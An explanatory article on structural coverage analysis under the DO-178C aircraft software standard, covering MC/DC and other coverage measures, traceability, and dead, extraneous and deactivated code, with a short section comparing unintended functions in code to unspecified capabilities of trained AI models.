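# Structural coverage analysis and the detection of unintended functions, from aircraft software to AI models

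## Unintended functions and why testing the requirements cannot find them

Structural coverage analysis is a step in verifying aircraft software. Engineers first test a program against its requirements, the written statements of what it must do. They then identify the code that those tests never ran, because it may contain an unintended function, something the software can do that no requirement asks for.

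The procedure comes from DO-178C, the standard that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), its European counterpart and other authorities use to judge airborne software. RTCA, an American standards body, completed it in 2011 together with its European equivalent, ED-12C. It is a light revision of DO-178B, from 1992, and most writing about the older version still applies.

Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, points out that the failure of an aircraft function includes malfunction and unintended function as well as loss, and that loss is often the least serious of the three. For example, a thrust reverser that fails to open lengthens the landing roll, while one that opens during the climb can cause a crash.

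Developers of large AI models have a related problem, since their models turn out to have abilities that nobody specified. Whether any of the aviation procedure applies to these models depends on its details.

### Requirements, software levels and tests

System engineers decide what the aircraft needs and assign part of the job to software. The software team turns its share into high-level requirements, which describe the program's behaviour as seen from outside. From these, designers write low-level requirements, detailed enough for a programmer to code from without further information. In a hypothetical landing-gear warning system, the high-level requirement might be to sound a horn whenever the aircraft is below 500 feet and the gear is not locked down. The low-level requirements would specify how often the software samples the altitude, which signal counts as "locked" and which output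 drives the horn.

Some software requirements do not come from a higher-level requirement. For example, if the processor board resets itself unless the software signals it every 50 milliseconds, the software must send that signal, though nothing about landing gear implies it. DO-178C calls such an addition a derived requirement. Holloway (2015) notes in *Explicate '78* that newcomers take the term to mean a requirement derived from a higher one, when it means a new one that was not. Some members of the drafting committee tried to change the term and failed.

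Derived requirements can arise at either level. According to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's own engineers, the 2011 revision made explicit that they may cover functions beyond those in the higher-level requirements. The standard therefore allows software to do more than its customers asked for, but the developers must justify each derived requirement and pass it to the people who assess the safety of the whole system.

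The amount of evidence a program needs depends on its software level, a grade from A to E. Engineers set the level during the safety assessment, based on how badly a failure of the software could affect the aircraft.

| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives in DO-178C | Requirements that need tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | High-level and low-level |
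| B | Hazardous: large loss of safety margin, possibly serious or fatal injuries | 69 | High-level and low-level |
| C | Major: significantly smaller safety margin or heavier crew workload | 62 | High-level and low-level |
| D | Minor: for example, a routine change of flight plan | 26 | High-level only |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | None |

Developers of level D software no longer have to write low-level requirements, which the FAA guide lists among the 2011 changes.

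Regulators attach probabilities to the failure categories, and a common figure for a catastrophic condition is $10^{-9}$ per flight-hour. Rushby gives one explanation of the figure. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about $10^7$ hours. If each aircraft has 10 systems, each with 10 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and none of the 100 conditions is to occur in the life of the fleet, each condition can have a rate of at most about $1/(10^7 \times 100) = 10^{-9}$ per hour. DO-178C sets no matching number for software. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a NASA publication by engineers from NASA, the FAA, Boeing and Rockwell Collins, states that the statistical methods that work for physical devices do not apply to programs. A higher software level instead requires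 more evidence that the code is correct, and for levels A to C that evidence includes structural coverage.

Most of the rest comes from requirements-based tests. Each test takes its inputs and expected result from a requirement, so the tester does not need to look at the code. For the gear horn, the tests would check that the horn sounds at 499 feet with the gear up, and that it stays silent at 501 feet with the gear up and at 499 feet with the gear locked. DO-178C also calls for robustness tests, which feed the program abnormal inputs, such as a negative altitude or the output of a failed sensor. A separate review, called requirements coverage analysis, then confirms that every requirement has adequate tests of both kinds.

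### What a clean set of results leaves open

Suppose a programmer needs a trigger for bench testing and adds a line that sends a "begin self-test" command to the brake controller whenever the altitude reads exactly 1,234 feet. The programmer then forgets to remove it. The tester's altitudes are mostly around 500 feet, with a few at the ends of the sensor's range and beyond, so no test uses 1,234. Every test passes and requirements coverage is complete, but on some later approach the altitude reads 1,234 feet and the brakes begin a self-test.

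The tester made no mistake here. A requirement specifies only the inputs relevant to it and the output to watch, with no indication of where else to look. Even a tester who happened to try 1,234 feet would be listening to the horn, which works correctly. Testing every combination of inputs is also impractical. Two 32-bit inputs have $2^{64}$ combinations, about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, which would take more than half a million years to test at a million per second.

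Unintended functions can also arise with less carelessness than it takes to forget a bench trick. Hayhurst and colleagues describe how any program of some size acquires structure that nobody could have predicted from its top-level specification. This structure belongs in a derived requirement. If the developers neglect to write that requirement, no test for it will exist, and requirements coverage analysis will not expose the gap, because it only checks the tests against the written requirements.

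Requirements can also be too coarse to determine what the code does. In the same tutorial, two programmers get the low-level requirement to monitor a stop light. One writes code that reports red if the red lamp is lit, and the other writes code that reports red if neither green nor yellow is lit. Hayhurst and colleagues present the two as equivalent, which is true as long as exactly one lamp is always lit. If all three lamps are dark, only the second program reports red. A tester who works from the requirement does not know which version is in the code, and may see no reason to test the signal with all lamps dark.

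This matters a great deal for DO-178C because of how the standard infers safety from testing. It contains no safety analysis of its own. Holloway's *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* spells out the reasoning it relies on: if the requirements include everything necessary for safety, then software that satisfies them is safe enough, so the developers need only show that it satisfies them. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) observes that this reasoning can fail when the high-level requirements poorly capture what the system needed, since the software may then meet them perfectly and still fail to do its job. It can also fail when the software does something harmful beyond its requirements, as the gear program does when it satisfies all of them and also interferes with the brakes. To conclude that software is safe because it meets its requirements, we must also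 assume that it does nothing else of consequence, and requirements-based tests supply very little evidence for that.

In *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 3 Report*, a Boeing study for the FAA, Chilenski and Kurtz (2007) draw the requirements and the implementation as two overlapping areas. The overlap contains the specified functions that were built, correctly or not. The rest of the requirements area contains specified functions that nobody built, which requirements coverage analysis will generally find. The rest of the implementation area contains functions that nobody specified. Requirements coverage analysis will generally miss these, but structural coverage analysis will generally find them.

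### The second check and its three purposes

The committee behind DO-178B knew about this gap. DO-248, a companion volume of clarifications, gives the committee's reasoning in its answer to frequently asked question 43, which Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce. According to that answer, requirements-based testing and requirements coverage analysis together give evidence that intended functions have been tested rigorously and completely, but they cannot fully do this for unintended functions. Code that has no link to a requirement may never run during the tests, and what it does could affect safety. The committee therefore needed an additional method, and found a "technically feasible solution" in structural coverage analysis.

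In structural coverage analysis, engineers run their existing tests, record which parts of the code those tests execute, and examine the rest. In the gear program, the self-test line would show up as never executed, and someone would have to explain it.

FAQ 43 gives structural coverage analysis three purposes: to provide evidence that the developers verified the code structure to the degree its software level requires, to support a demonstration that unintended functions are absent, and to establish how thorough the requirements-based tests were. The third purpose matters in practice because testers need to know when they may stop. According to Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, the agreed limit is based on coverage.

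Of the three purposes of the analysis, Holloway finds only the thoroughness of the tests stated in DO-178C itself. The other two come from the FAQ in DO-248, which clarifies the standard without adding to it. DO-178C did, however, add confidence in the absence of unintended functionality to the general aims of verification, where DO-178B had required only that the code satisfy its requirements. The FAQ also claims only "a greater level of confidence" that nothing unintended is present, provided that testing shows the intended functions work and coverage analysis shows all the code is reachable and adequately tested.

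According to a note to the FAQ, code counts as exercised only if it has run and somebody has compared its behaviour with the requirement to which it traces. Without that condition, when the tester tried 1,234 feet by luck, a coverage tool would mark the self-test line as executed, and the results would lose the only sign that the line exists.

### Why tests written from the code cannot do the job

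To exercise all the code, a tester could read it and write a test for every part. This is structural testing. DO-178A, published in 1985, required it without specifying what kind or how much. DO-178B dropped the requirement, and people have confused structural testing with structural coverage analysis ever since. People in the field still talk of "MC/DC testing", although MC/DC is a coverage measure, the strictest in DO-178C. Holloway suggests that they are either speaking very loosely or do not know what they are talking about.

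FAQ 44 in the same volume explains the objection. A tester who works from the code tends to take what the code does as the expected result. In the gear program, the tester finds the branch at 1,234 feet, enters that altitude, sees the self-test command go out and records a pass. Coverage reaches 100 percent, and the unintended function now has a passing test that treats it as correct. The method also misses functions the programmer left out. If the programmer forgot to handle a failed altitude sensor, there is no code for that case, so a tester who starts from the code will never write a test for it. Hayhurst and colleagues conclude that structural testing confirms, at best, that the compiled program and the processor faithfully carry out the source code.

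Structural coverage analysis avoids this because engineers derive the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code. When they find code that no test exercised, they look for the cause, and any test they add must also be derived from a requirement. Rushby points out that, under the strictest coverage measure, such tests can reach nearly every branch of the code only if the requirements have essentially the same branches, so the measure also forces developers to write very detailed requirements. Writing them is a large part of the cost. The method depends on this detail, because unexercised code is suspicious only if the requirements were detailed enough for the tests to reach the rest of the code.

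### Trained models and their capabilities

A trained AI model's behaviour comes from numbers set during training rather than from code that programmers write line by line. The program that runs a neural network is short and general. It takes the input as numbers, multiplies them by a large table of other numbers, called weights, and adds up the products. It then applies a simple function, such as replacing negative results with zero, and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same with its own table. Large language models have billions of weights, some more than a trillion. Starting from random weights, a training program runs the model on examples, computes a loss $L$ that measures how far the output was from the wanted one, and works out how $L$ would change if each weight $w$ moved slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces $L$, $w \leftarrow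 w - \eta\,\partial L/\partial w$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and repeats this many times. For a language model, the examples are at first mostly passages of text, and the wanted output is the next word or piece of a word. Later stages adjust the weights to make answers that people or automatic checks rate highly more likely.

The resulting model has capabilities. A capability is a kind of task that the model can perform when suitably prompted, equipped or further trained, such as translating Portuguese or finding a bug in a program. Developers train for some of these directly. But predicting the next word is not specific to any one task, so a model that becomes good at it across a large share of the world's writing also picks up many other capabilities. Nobody wrote a requirement for each one or has a complete list. Some capabilities appear only with the right prompting, equipment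 or further training, so a model can have one that never shows in ordinary use.

In *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, Cofer, an engineer at Collins Aerospace who served on the DO-178C committee, writes that unintended behaviour in conventional software comes from identifiable parts, such as particular lines of code. In machine learning, it may emerge from the training data, and an input unlike anything in training may produce new internal activity and unexpected, possibly dangerous output. Engineers can find the self-test line in the gear program because it is a separate line that the tests never execute. A language model runs the same short program, with many of the same weights, whether it is translating a letter or doing something its developer never thought of. This leaves open what corresponds to unrequested code in a model, where nobody wrote the behaviour.

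## Measuring which parts of the code the tests have exercised

Engineers have to choose what to count before they can report how much of a program their tests exercised. The simplest unit is the statement, a single instruction in the source code, which is the text that programmers write. Finer measures count what happens at decisions. In DO-178C, a decision is an expression that is either true or false, and its conditions are its smallest true-or-false parts, which contain no "and", "or" or "not". For example, "door open and engine off" is a decision with two conditions.

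Ground spoilers give an example with three. They are panels on top of the wing that rise after touchdown, so that the wing stops producing lift and the aircraft's weight settles on its wheels. If they rose in flight, the aircraft could crash, so the software that commands them would be level A. A hypothetical requirement might be to deploy the spoilers if the wheels carry weight (A) or spin faster than 72 knots (B), and the pilot has armed the system (C). Wheel speed is included because in a gentle landing the wheels spin up before they carry much weight. The programmer writes:

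```
if (A or B) and C then
    deploy spoilers
end if
```

Three letters can then describe a test by its values of A, B and C, in that order. In the test TFT, the wheels carry weight but turn slowly, and the pilot has armed the system, so the spoilers should deploy.

### Six measures of coverage

| Measure | What the tests must do | Tests that achieve it for "A or B" | Levels that require it |
|---|---|---|---|
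| Statement coverage | Run every statement | TF | A, B, C |
| Decision coverage | Make every decision come out both true and false | TF, FF | A, B |
| Condition coverage | Make every condition both true and false | TF, FT | None |
| Condition/decision coverage | Do both of these, for decisions and for conditions | TT, FF | None |
| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | Also show that each condition affects the outcome independently | TF, FT, FF | A |
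| Multiple condition coverage | Try every combination of conditions | TT, TF, FT, FF | None |

All of these except statement coverage also require the tests to use every entry and exit point in the program. DO-178C requires no structural coverage below level C. *Software Verification Tools Assessment Study* (Santhanam, Chilenski and colleagues, 2007) reports the same for level D under the older DO-178B.

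To compare the measures of coverage within decisions, Hayhurst and colleagues use the decision "A or B", which is also the part of the spoiler code that detects the ground. The tests in the table show what each measure can miss.

Statement coverage needs only one test, TF, because it reaches the command inside the "if". A program that deployed the spoilers every time would pass that test. In his 1979 textbook, which Hayhurst and colleagues cite, Glenford Myers wrote that statement coverage is so weak that it is "generally considered useless".

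Decision coverage adds FF, so the tests now check that the spoilers can stay down. But B is false in both tests, so a program that ignored wheel speed would pass. Condition coverage fixes this by requiring B to be true in one test and false in another, but "A or B" can still be true both times, in which case the tests never check that the spoilers stay down. Condition/decision coverage combines the two requirements, and TT and FF satisfy it. Since A and B always agree in those tests, a program that used "A and B", A alone or B alone instead of "A or B" would also pass.

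MC/DC rules out all of these errors. Only A changes between FF and TF, and only B changes between FF and FT, and the outcome changes both times. Multiple condition coverage adds TT, the only test that would reveal that a programmer had mistakenly written "A or B, but not both".

*Efficient Test Data Generation for MC/DC with OCL and Search* (2024) notes that MC/DC subsumes statement, decision, condition and condition/decision coverage. Tests that achieve MC/DC therefore also meet the coverage requirements for levels B and C.

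### How four tests isolate three conditions

Four tests achieve MC/DC for the whole spoiler decision.

| Test | Wheels carry weight (A) | Wheels spin fast (B) | Pilot has armed the system (C) | Spoilers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | Yes | No | Yes | Deploy |
| FFT | No | No | Yes | Stay down |
| FTT | No | Yes | Yes | Deploy |
| TFF | Yes | No | No | Stay down |

TFT and FFT differ only in whether the wheels carry weight. The spoilers deploy in only one of these tests, so the weight alone made the difference. FTT and FFT isolate wheel speed in the same way, and TFT and TFF isolate whether the system is armed. In *An Investigation of Three Forms of the Modified Condition Decision Coverage (MCDC)*, Chilenski (2001) calls such a pair an independence pair. TFT and FFT each belong to two pairs, so three conditions need only four tests.

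Suppose the testers run only TFT, FFT and FTF. Condition/decision coverage is complete, because each condition and the decision itself are true in at least one test and false in another. But the wheels spin fast only in FTF, where the pilot has not armed the system, so the spoilers stay down regardless of wheel speed. A program that ignored wheel speed would therefore pass all three tests.

Hayhurst and colleagues describe a procedure for checking MC/DC by hand:

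1. The inspector draws the decision as a circuit. For the spoilers, A and B enter an "or" gate, whose output enters an "and" gate together with C.
2. The inspector writes the values from each test on the wires.
3. For each gate, the inspector strikes out the tests whose result at that gate cannot influence the final output. For example, if C is false, the "and" gate gives false whatever the "or" gate produces. Engineers call this masking.
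4. The inspector compares the remaining tests with a fixed minimum for each gate. An "or" gate needs one test with all its inputs false, and one test for each input in which only that input is true. An "and" gate needs one test with all its inputs true, and one for each input in which only that input is false.
5. The inspector confirms that the outputs of the circuit match the expected results of the tests.

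In the spoiler circuit, the "or" gate must be tested with the inputs FF, TF and FT, which the tests FFT, TFT and FTT supply. If the testers had used FTF instead of FTT, the inspector would strike out that test for the "or" gate and find that FT is missing.

Around 2000, engineers still did most of this analysis by hand, according to Kvalsvik's *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection* (2025). Specialised tools took over much of the work, and several compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions, have since added MC/DC measurement. Green Hills added it in 2019, Clang in 2023 and GCC in 2024.

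Kvalsvik, who wrote the GCC version, explains that the compiler adds instructions that keep two rows of bits for each decision, one for conditions that were true and one for conditions that were false. Whenever the program evaluates a condition, these instructions set the matching bit and clear the bits of any earlier conditions that the new value masks. Once the decision has an outcome, they copy the remaining bits into a permanent record. For the spoiler decision, TFT, FFT, FTT and TFF set all six bits, while TFT, FFT and FTF set only five, missing the one for B being true.

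MC/DC does little to check the numbers in a condition. "Faster than 72 knots" is a single condition, so tests at 0 and 140 knots can satisfy MC/DC even if the programmer typed 27 instead of 72. Hayhurst and colleagues therefore recommend that the requirements-based tests include values just below, exactly at and just above the threshold.

### A branch that no requirement asks for

Technicians sometimes need to raise the spoilers on the ground to inspect them. Suppose a programmer adds a shortcut for this, and nobody writes a requirement for it:

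```
if (A or B) and C then
    deploy spoilers
end if
if maintenance_code = 4711 then
    deploy spoilers
end if
```

The requirements have not changed, so neither have the tests, and TFT, FFT, FTT and TFF all still pass. But the program now has two decisions, which have four possible outcomes. The tests make the first decision both true and false, but the second is always false because no test enters the code. The tests therefore cover three of the four outcomes, or 75 percent. When the engineers trace the missing outcome, they find the maintenance branch and must explain where it came from. Statement coverage also exposes the branch, because the command inside it never runs, so a level C project would find it too.

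The shortcut is harder to find if the programmer puts it inside the existing decision:

```
if ((A or B) and C) or maintenance_code = 4711 then
    deploy spoilers
end if
```

The four tests now run every statement and make the only decision true twice and false twice. Statement and decision coverage are both 100 percent, so engineers working to level B or C would see no coverage gap to investigate. MC/DC is incomplete because no test made the maintenance condition true. Decision coverage can find unrequested code that has its own branch, but MC/DC may be needed to find an unrequested condition inside a decision that the tests already exercise.

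### The number of tests

*Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing* (Chilenski and Miller, 1994) was the first published description of MC/DC, which engineers had developed for complex logic in safety-critical software. Hayhurst and colleagues repeat a legend that some people had once wanted to require multiple condition coverage for level A. The obstacle is that a decision with $n$ separate inputs has $2^n$ combinations to test, while MC/DC typically needs about $n+1$ tests, a starting test and one more for each input.

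For 36 conditions, each with its own input, a tester who ran 100 tests a second would need

$$\frac{2^{36}}{100} \approx 6.9 \times 10^8 \text{ seconds} \approx 22 \text{ years}$$

to try every combination. With one printed line per result, the paper would make a stack about 68 miles high. MC/DC would take about 37 tests, which would run in less than half a second.

Decisions this long exist but are rare. Chilenski extracted the logical expressions from five line replaceable units, the electronics boxes that mechanics can swap in and out of an aircraft. All five belonged to level A systems and came from two airplane models in 1995. The last two columns of the table follow from the formulas $n+1$ and $2^n$, again assuming a separate input for each condition.

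| Conditions in the expression | Expressions found | Tests for MC/DC | Tests for every combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,491 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2,262 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 685 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 391 | 5 | 16 |
| 5 | 131 | 6 | 32 |
| 6–10 | 219 | 7–11 | 64–1,024 |
| 11–15 | 35 | 12–16 | 2,048–32,768 |
| 16–20 | 36 | 17–21 | 65,536–about 1 million |
| 21–35 | 4 | 22–36 | about 2 million–34 billion |
| 36–76 | 2 | 37–77 | about 69 billion–$7.6 \times 10^{22}$ |

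About 81 percent of the 20,256 expressions have a single condition. For these, MC/DC and decision coverage both require just one true and one false result. More than 98 percent of all the expressions have at most five conditions, so testers could try every combination in nearly all of them. The few long expressions make multiple condition coverage impractical as a general rule.

Even so, Hayhurst and Veerhusen report in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that more than 75 percent of respondents to a 1999 survey of the aviation software industry called the MC/DC requirement difficult, and 74 percent called its cost substantial or nearly prohibitive. If most decisions are so short, the number of tests per decision explains little of this, so the cost may come more from the detailed requirements that Rushby describes.

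### Unique-cause and masking MC/DC

The DO-178B glossary says to show that a condition has an independent effect by varying it while holding all the others fixed. Engineers call this unique-cause MC/DC. It fails for some decisions, such as "(A and B) or (A and C)". The standard counts each appearance of A as a separate condition, so a tester would have to change the first A while holding the second fixed, which is impossible. The same problem arises with conditions such as "speed = 0" and "speed ≠ 0", since changing one always changes the other.

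Masking MC/DC solves this by letting other conditions change as long as they cannot affect the outcome. In "(A and B) or (A and C)", the tester sets B to true and C to false, then changes A. Both appearances of A change, but the second has no effect because C is false, so any change in the outcome must come from the first.

Masking MC/DC can also need fewer tests. Suppose the spoiler requirement also lets the pilot select reverse thrust (D) instead of arming the system, so the decision becomes "(A or B) and (C or D)". Unique-cause MC/DC needs five tests for this decision, while masking MC/DC needs four: TFTF, FTFT, FFTF and TFFF. The pair FTFT and TFFF shows the effect of D even though A and B also change, because "A or B" is true in both tests.

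For a decision with $n$ conditions, Kvalsvik gives a minimum of $\lceil 2\sqrt{n} \rceil$ tests for masking MC/DC and $n+1$ for unique-cause MC/DC. With 36 conditions, the minimums are 12 and 37. Masking MC/DC needs fewer tests only when the decision has a suitable structure. A plain chain of "and"s needs $n+1$ tests under either form. Hayhurst and colleagues expect the two forms to need about the same number of tests in general.

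Even when the number of tests is the same, masking gives testers more choice. In the four-condition decision, nine pairs of tests can isolate A under masking, compared with three under the unique-cause rule. The tests that engineers have already written from the requirements are therefore more likely to include a suitable pair. Chilenski found little difference between the forms in their ability to detect errors, and recommended masking because of this wider choice. However, a person or a tool has to analyse the logic of each decision to confirm that the other changes had no effect. At a meeting in February 2001, members of the Certification Authorities Software Team, a group of specialists from the regulators, agreed that masking was an acceptable way to meet the MC/DC objective.

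### Short-circuit logic and compiled code

In many programs, the processor stops evaluating a decision as soon as the outcome is certain. Engineers call this short-circuit logic. C always does this for its ordinary "and" and "or" operators, while Ada, a language common in aircraft software, has separate operators for it. With short-circuit operators in the spoiler code, the processor skips B if A is true, and skips C if both A and B are false. FFT and FFF are then effectively the same test, because the processor doesn't evaluate C in either.

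People disagree about how MC/DC applies to such code. The clarifications in DO-248B suggest treating each short-circuited condition as a separate decision. Each condition then only has to evaluate to true at least once and to false at least once. The tests TFT, FFT and FTF achieve that for the spoiler code, but a program that ignores wheel speed also passes all three. Santhanam and colleagues show a similar weakness with the expression "(A and B) or C". They still recommend accepting the DO-248B approach, partly because it gives the same result as rewriting the code with nested "if" statements, but they say that not all of them agreed.

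The same problem affects tools that measure coverage on the object code, the processor instructions that the compiler produces. With short-circuit operators, the compiler usually turns each condition into a jump, an instruction that can send the processor to either of two places. Some tools record whether each jump went both ways and treat this as equivalent to MC/DC. The spoiler code has three jumps, and the tests TFT, FFT and FTF exercise each jump both ways without achieving MC/DC.

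The reason is that the processor can reach the check of C by two routes, either because A was true or because B was, and the tool does not record which route led to which outcome. Kvalsvik cites a proof by Comar and colleagues that covering both directions of every jump guarantees MC/DC if only one route leads to each condition. A decision can also produce no jump at all, for example when the processor copies a true-or-false value from one variable to another. One test then exercises all of the object code, while decision coverage needs two tests. For these reasons, Santhanam and colleagues recommend against using jump coverage as a substitute for MC/DC.

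DO-178C allows engineers to measure coverage on the source code, but this leaves some object code unexamined. One line of source can become many instructions, some of which the programmer never wrote, such as a check that a position in a list is within range. Hayhurst and colleagues quote an estimate by the software engineer Boris Beizer that tests with full statement coverage of the source may cover 75 percent or less of the object code. At level A, engineers must therefore verify that any instructions they cannot trace directly to the source are correct. They do not have to achieve MC/DC on those instructions, although many people believe they do. Engineers may instead measure all coverage on the object code if they show that this is equivalent to coverage of the source.

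### Data and control coupling

A program can have full MC/DC and still contain connections between its components that no test has exercised. At levels A to C, DO-178C therefore also requires engineers to confirm by analysis that the requirements-based tests exercised the data coupling and control coupling between components. Two components have data coupling if one depends on data that the other can change. They have control coupling if one influences whether or when the other runs.

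Suppose the spoiler component gets the wheel speed from the braking component. If testers run the spoiler component alone and enter the speeds themselves, they can run all its code and achieve MC/DC without using the real connection. Those tests would miss a fault that made the braking component keep reporting the last speed from takeoff after the wheels had retracted and stopped. Condition B would then be true in the air, and the spoilers would deploy when the pilot armed the system during the approach.

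### What the definitions leave to the tool makers

Most projects measure coverage with tools, and the makers of those tools have to settle questions that the standard leaves open. Santhanam and colleagues discuss ten of these questions.

Measuring statement coverage requires deciding what counts as a statement. In Ada, a subprogram can return to its caller at its last line without an explicit "return". If a tool counted this implicit return as a statement, tests that would otherwise achieve full coverage could fall short of it. Santhanam and colleagues recommend leaving it out. They would count declarations, because a declaration that introduces a variable and gives it an initial value can produce instructions that run.

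The meaning of "decision" causes more trouble because many software engineers use it only for places where the program branches. The Certification Authorities Software Team took the position that it covers every true-or-false expression, including one that the program stores for later. Under the narrower meaning, a programmer could compute "(A or B) and C, or the maintenance code" on one line, store the result and branch on it later. MC/DC would then apply only to the stored value, and the unrequested maintenance-code condition would escape the check.

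Even with the broader definition, the layout of the code affects the result. A programmer can split the spoiler logic into two lines, one that computes "on the ground" from A or B, and one that checks "on the ground and C". Hayhurst and colleagues point out that tests can achieve MC/DC on each line without achieving it on the combined expression. For example, the tests TFT, FFT and FTF satisfy MC/DC after the split but fail to isolate wheel speed in the one-line version, although both versions behave identically.

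In C, a tool may have trouble recognising a decision, because programmers often store true and false as whole numbers. The tool then has to work out from the surrounding code whether a number represents a quantity or a true/false value.

Santhanam and colleagues ran small test programs through three coverage tools to see how they handled such questions, and found anomalies in all three. Some of the ambiguities remain in DO-178C. *Structural Coverage Analysis of Entry and Exit Points* (Kozyrev, 2022) notes that the standard requires decision coverage to include every entry and exit point but defines neither term, so tool makers supply their own definitions. Two tools can therefore report different coverage for the same program and tests.

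## Tracing unexercised code to its cause and resolving it

Coverage analysis identifies code that the tests never exercised. To find out why the tests missed a piece of code, engineers look for the requirement behind it, so they need a record that links code to requirements.

DO-178C calls this record trace data. It links each system requirement given to the software team to high-level requirements, those to low-level requirements, and those to the code. For the ground spoilers, part of the record might look like this:

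| Item | Content | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| System requirement | Raise the spoilers after touchdown | Aircraft requirements |
| High-level requirement | Deploy if the wheels carry weight or spin faster than 72 knots, and the pilot has armed the system | System requirement |
| Low-level requirement | Read the three inputs every 20 milliseconds, combine them and set the deploy output | High-level requirement |
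| Code | `if (A or B) and C then deploy spoilers` | Low-level requirement |
| Code | `if maintenance_code = 4711 then deploy spoilers` | None |

The links must work in both directions, a rule that *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012) lists among the changes in the revision. Engineers can follow the links down from a requirement to check that it was implemented, or up from the code (a backward trace) to find code without a requirement. Other links connect requirements to test cases, test cases to the procedures that run them, and procedures to results.

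The standard does not prescribe a format for trace data, so a team may link a low-level requirement to a whole procedure, a named block of code that can be hundreds of lines long. The maintenance branch would then share its procedure's link, and a reviewer who checked only the links would find nothing missing. Coverage analysis identifies the individual lines that the tests did not run. However, a careful backward trace can find unrequested code that coverage analysis misses because the tests happen to run it.

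### A line with no parent

A reviewer who finds a line of code with no parent requirement asks what it is for. There may be a harmless explanation, for example that the designers forgot to write a derived requirement for the signal that stops the processor board from resetting itself. If nobody can explain the line, the reviewer needs to know whether it can run in service, what it would do to the aircraft, and whether the people who assess system safety know about it.

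Adding a derived requirement at this stage is legitimate but easy to abuse. Suppose the spoiler team writes "deploy the spoilers when the maintenance code is 4711" and links the branch to it. A tester enters 4711, the spoilers deploy and the test passes. Coverage rises from three of the four decision outcomes to all four, and every line now traces to a requirement. But the spoilers will still deploy in flight if the maintenance code is ever 4711. The team has only copied the software's behaviour into the requirements, so the new test is no better than one written from the source code.

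The safety assessment is supposed to catch this, because the team must submit each derived requirement and its justification for review. An assessor who reads that technicians need to inspect the spoilers should ask what prevents the same thing from happening in the air.

This only works if the developers recognise the requirement as derived. They could instead link it to the existing high-level requirement about deploying the spoilers, and it would then look like an ordinary refinement. According to Pothon, the DO-178C definition closes this gap because it depends more on a requirement's content than on its links. A requirement with a parent is still derived if it specifies behaviour beyond that parent. Pothon thinks the old wording already allowed this reading, and warns that applying it correctly takes an experienced team. The team has to judge whether a requirement about maintenance codes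 goes beyond one about landing, because no tool can determine this.

### Four ways to resolve a gap

The way to resolve unexecuted code depends on its cause. Hayhurst and colleagues list the four causes that DO-178B recognised: shortcomings in the tests, inadequate requirements, dead code and deactivated code. DO-178C keeps this list but widens "dead code" to "extraneous code".

If the tests are incomplete, engineers add the missing test. For example, if they forgot to test the spoilers with the wheels spinning fast but carrying no weight, they can take the inputs and expected result from the existing requirement. They may also need to recheck their requirements coverage analysis, which should have revealed the omission.

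If the requirements are incomplete or wrong, engineers correct them, then write tests for the corrected version. If no requirement calls for the code, they remove it. If they have kept inactive code on purpose, they justify keeping it and show that it cannot run by accident.

Sometimes the investigation finds an ordinary coding error instead. In an example from Hayhurst and colleagues, a requirement calls for a true result when A is true and exactly one of B and C is true. The programmer types B in place of A, so the code checks whether B is true and exactly one of B and C is true. The tests FFT, TFF, TTF and TTT all give the required results. They would achieve MC/DC on the correct code but not on the faulty code, because no test shows the effect of "exactly one" when B is false.

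An engineer who returns to the requirement to fill this gap might choose the test TFT. The requirement specifies true for that test, but the code returns false, so the test reveals the error.

### Dead, extraneous and deactivated code

Extraneous code is code or data that traces to no system or software requirement. Dead code is extraneous executable object code (or data) that exists because of a development error and that the computer cannot run (or use) in any operational configuration. Deactivated code does trace to a requirement, but by design it either never runs or runs only in certain configurations.

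| Kind of code | Traces to a requirement? | Can it run in service? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | No | No | A branch for maintenance code 4711 that follows a check rejecting all codes above 999 |
| Extraneous but not dead | No | Possibly | The maintenance branch in the spoiler program |
| Deactivated | Yes | Only in the intended configurations, if any | Control of an extra pair of spoilers that only a longer version of the aircraft has |

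DO-178B had no term for extraneous code, and its definition of dead code covered only code that cannot run. The maintenance branch can run and has no requirement, so under DO-178B it was neither dead nor deactivated, although it is more dangerous than dead code. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 22/WG 23 (2010), an international working group on programming languages, quotes the DO-178B definition in a draft on vulnerabilities and also warns about code that developers believe to be dead but that runs inadvertently. This mistake matters less under DO-178C's wider term, because the team has to deal with the code whether or not it can run.

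The team normally removes extraneous code. Pothon describes one exception that DO-178C added, which allows the code to stay in the source if the team shows that it is absent from the executable object code and has procedures to keep it out of later releases. This could apply to a debugging routine that the compiler leaves out of the delivered program.

Defensive code can be mistaken for dead code because ordinary tests may never trigger it. For example, a program may check for a negative wheel speed that no working sensor would report. DO-178C treats such code as a necessary part of the implementation, but the team must still write requirements for it. According to Pothon, the companion volume DO-248C explains that good programming practice does not replace a requirement for the correct response to abnormal inputs. With such a requirement, a robustness test can exercise the check.

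DO-178C changed when teams must address deactivated code more than it changed what the term means. DO-178B addressed such code mainly in the context of integrating the software or investigating coverage gaps. It called for design documents to describe how the code would stay inactive, but its section on design gave no guidance on this. Under DO-178C, the team must identify deactivated code in its plans, including the one it submits to the certification authority. The designers must create a mechanism that prevents accidental activation, and the team must develop the deactivated code by the same process as the rest of the software.

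The evidence needed depends on whether the code will ever run. For code that no configuration uses, such as an option for a future aircraft, engineers combine analysis and testing to show that it cannot run inadvertently. They may also develop it to a lower software level or verify it less if the safety assessment supports this. For code that runs in some approved configurations, they must set up those configurations and test them enough to reach the normal coverage.

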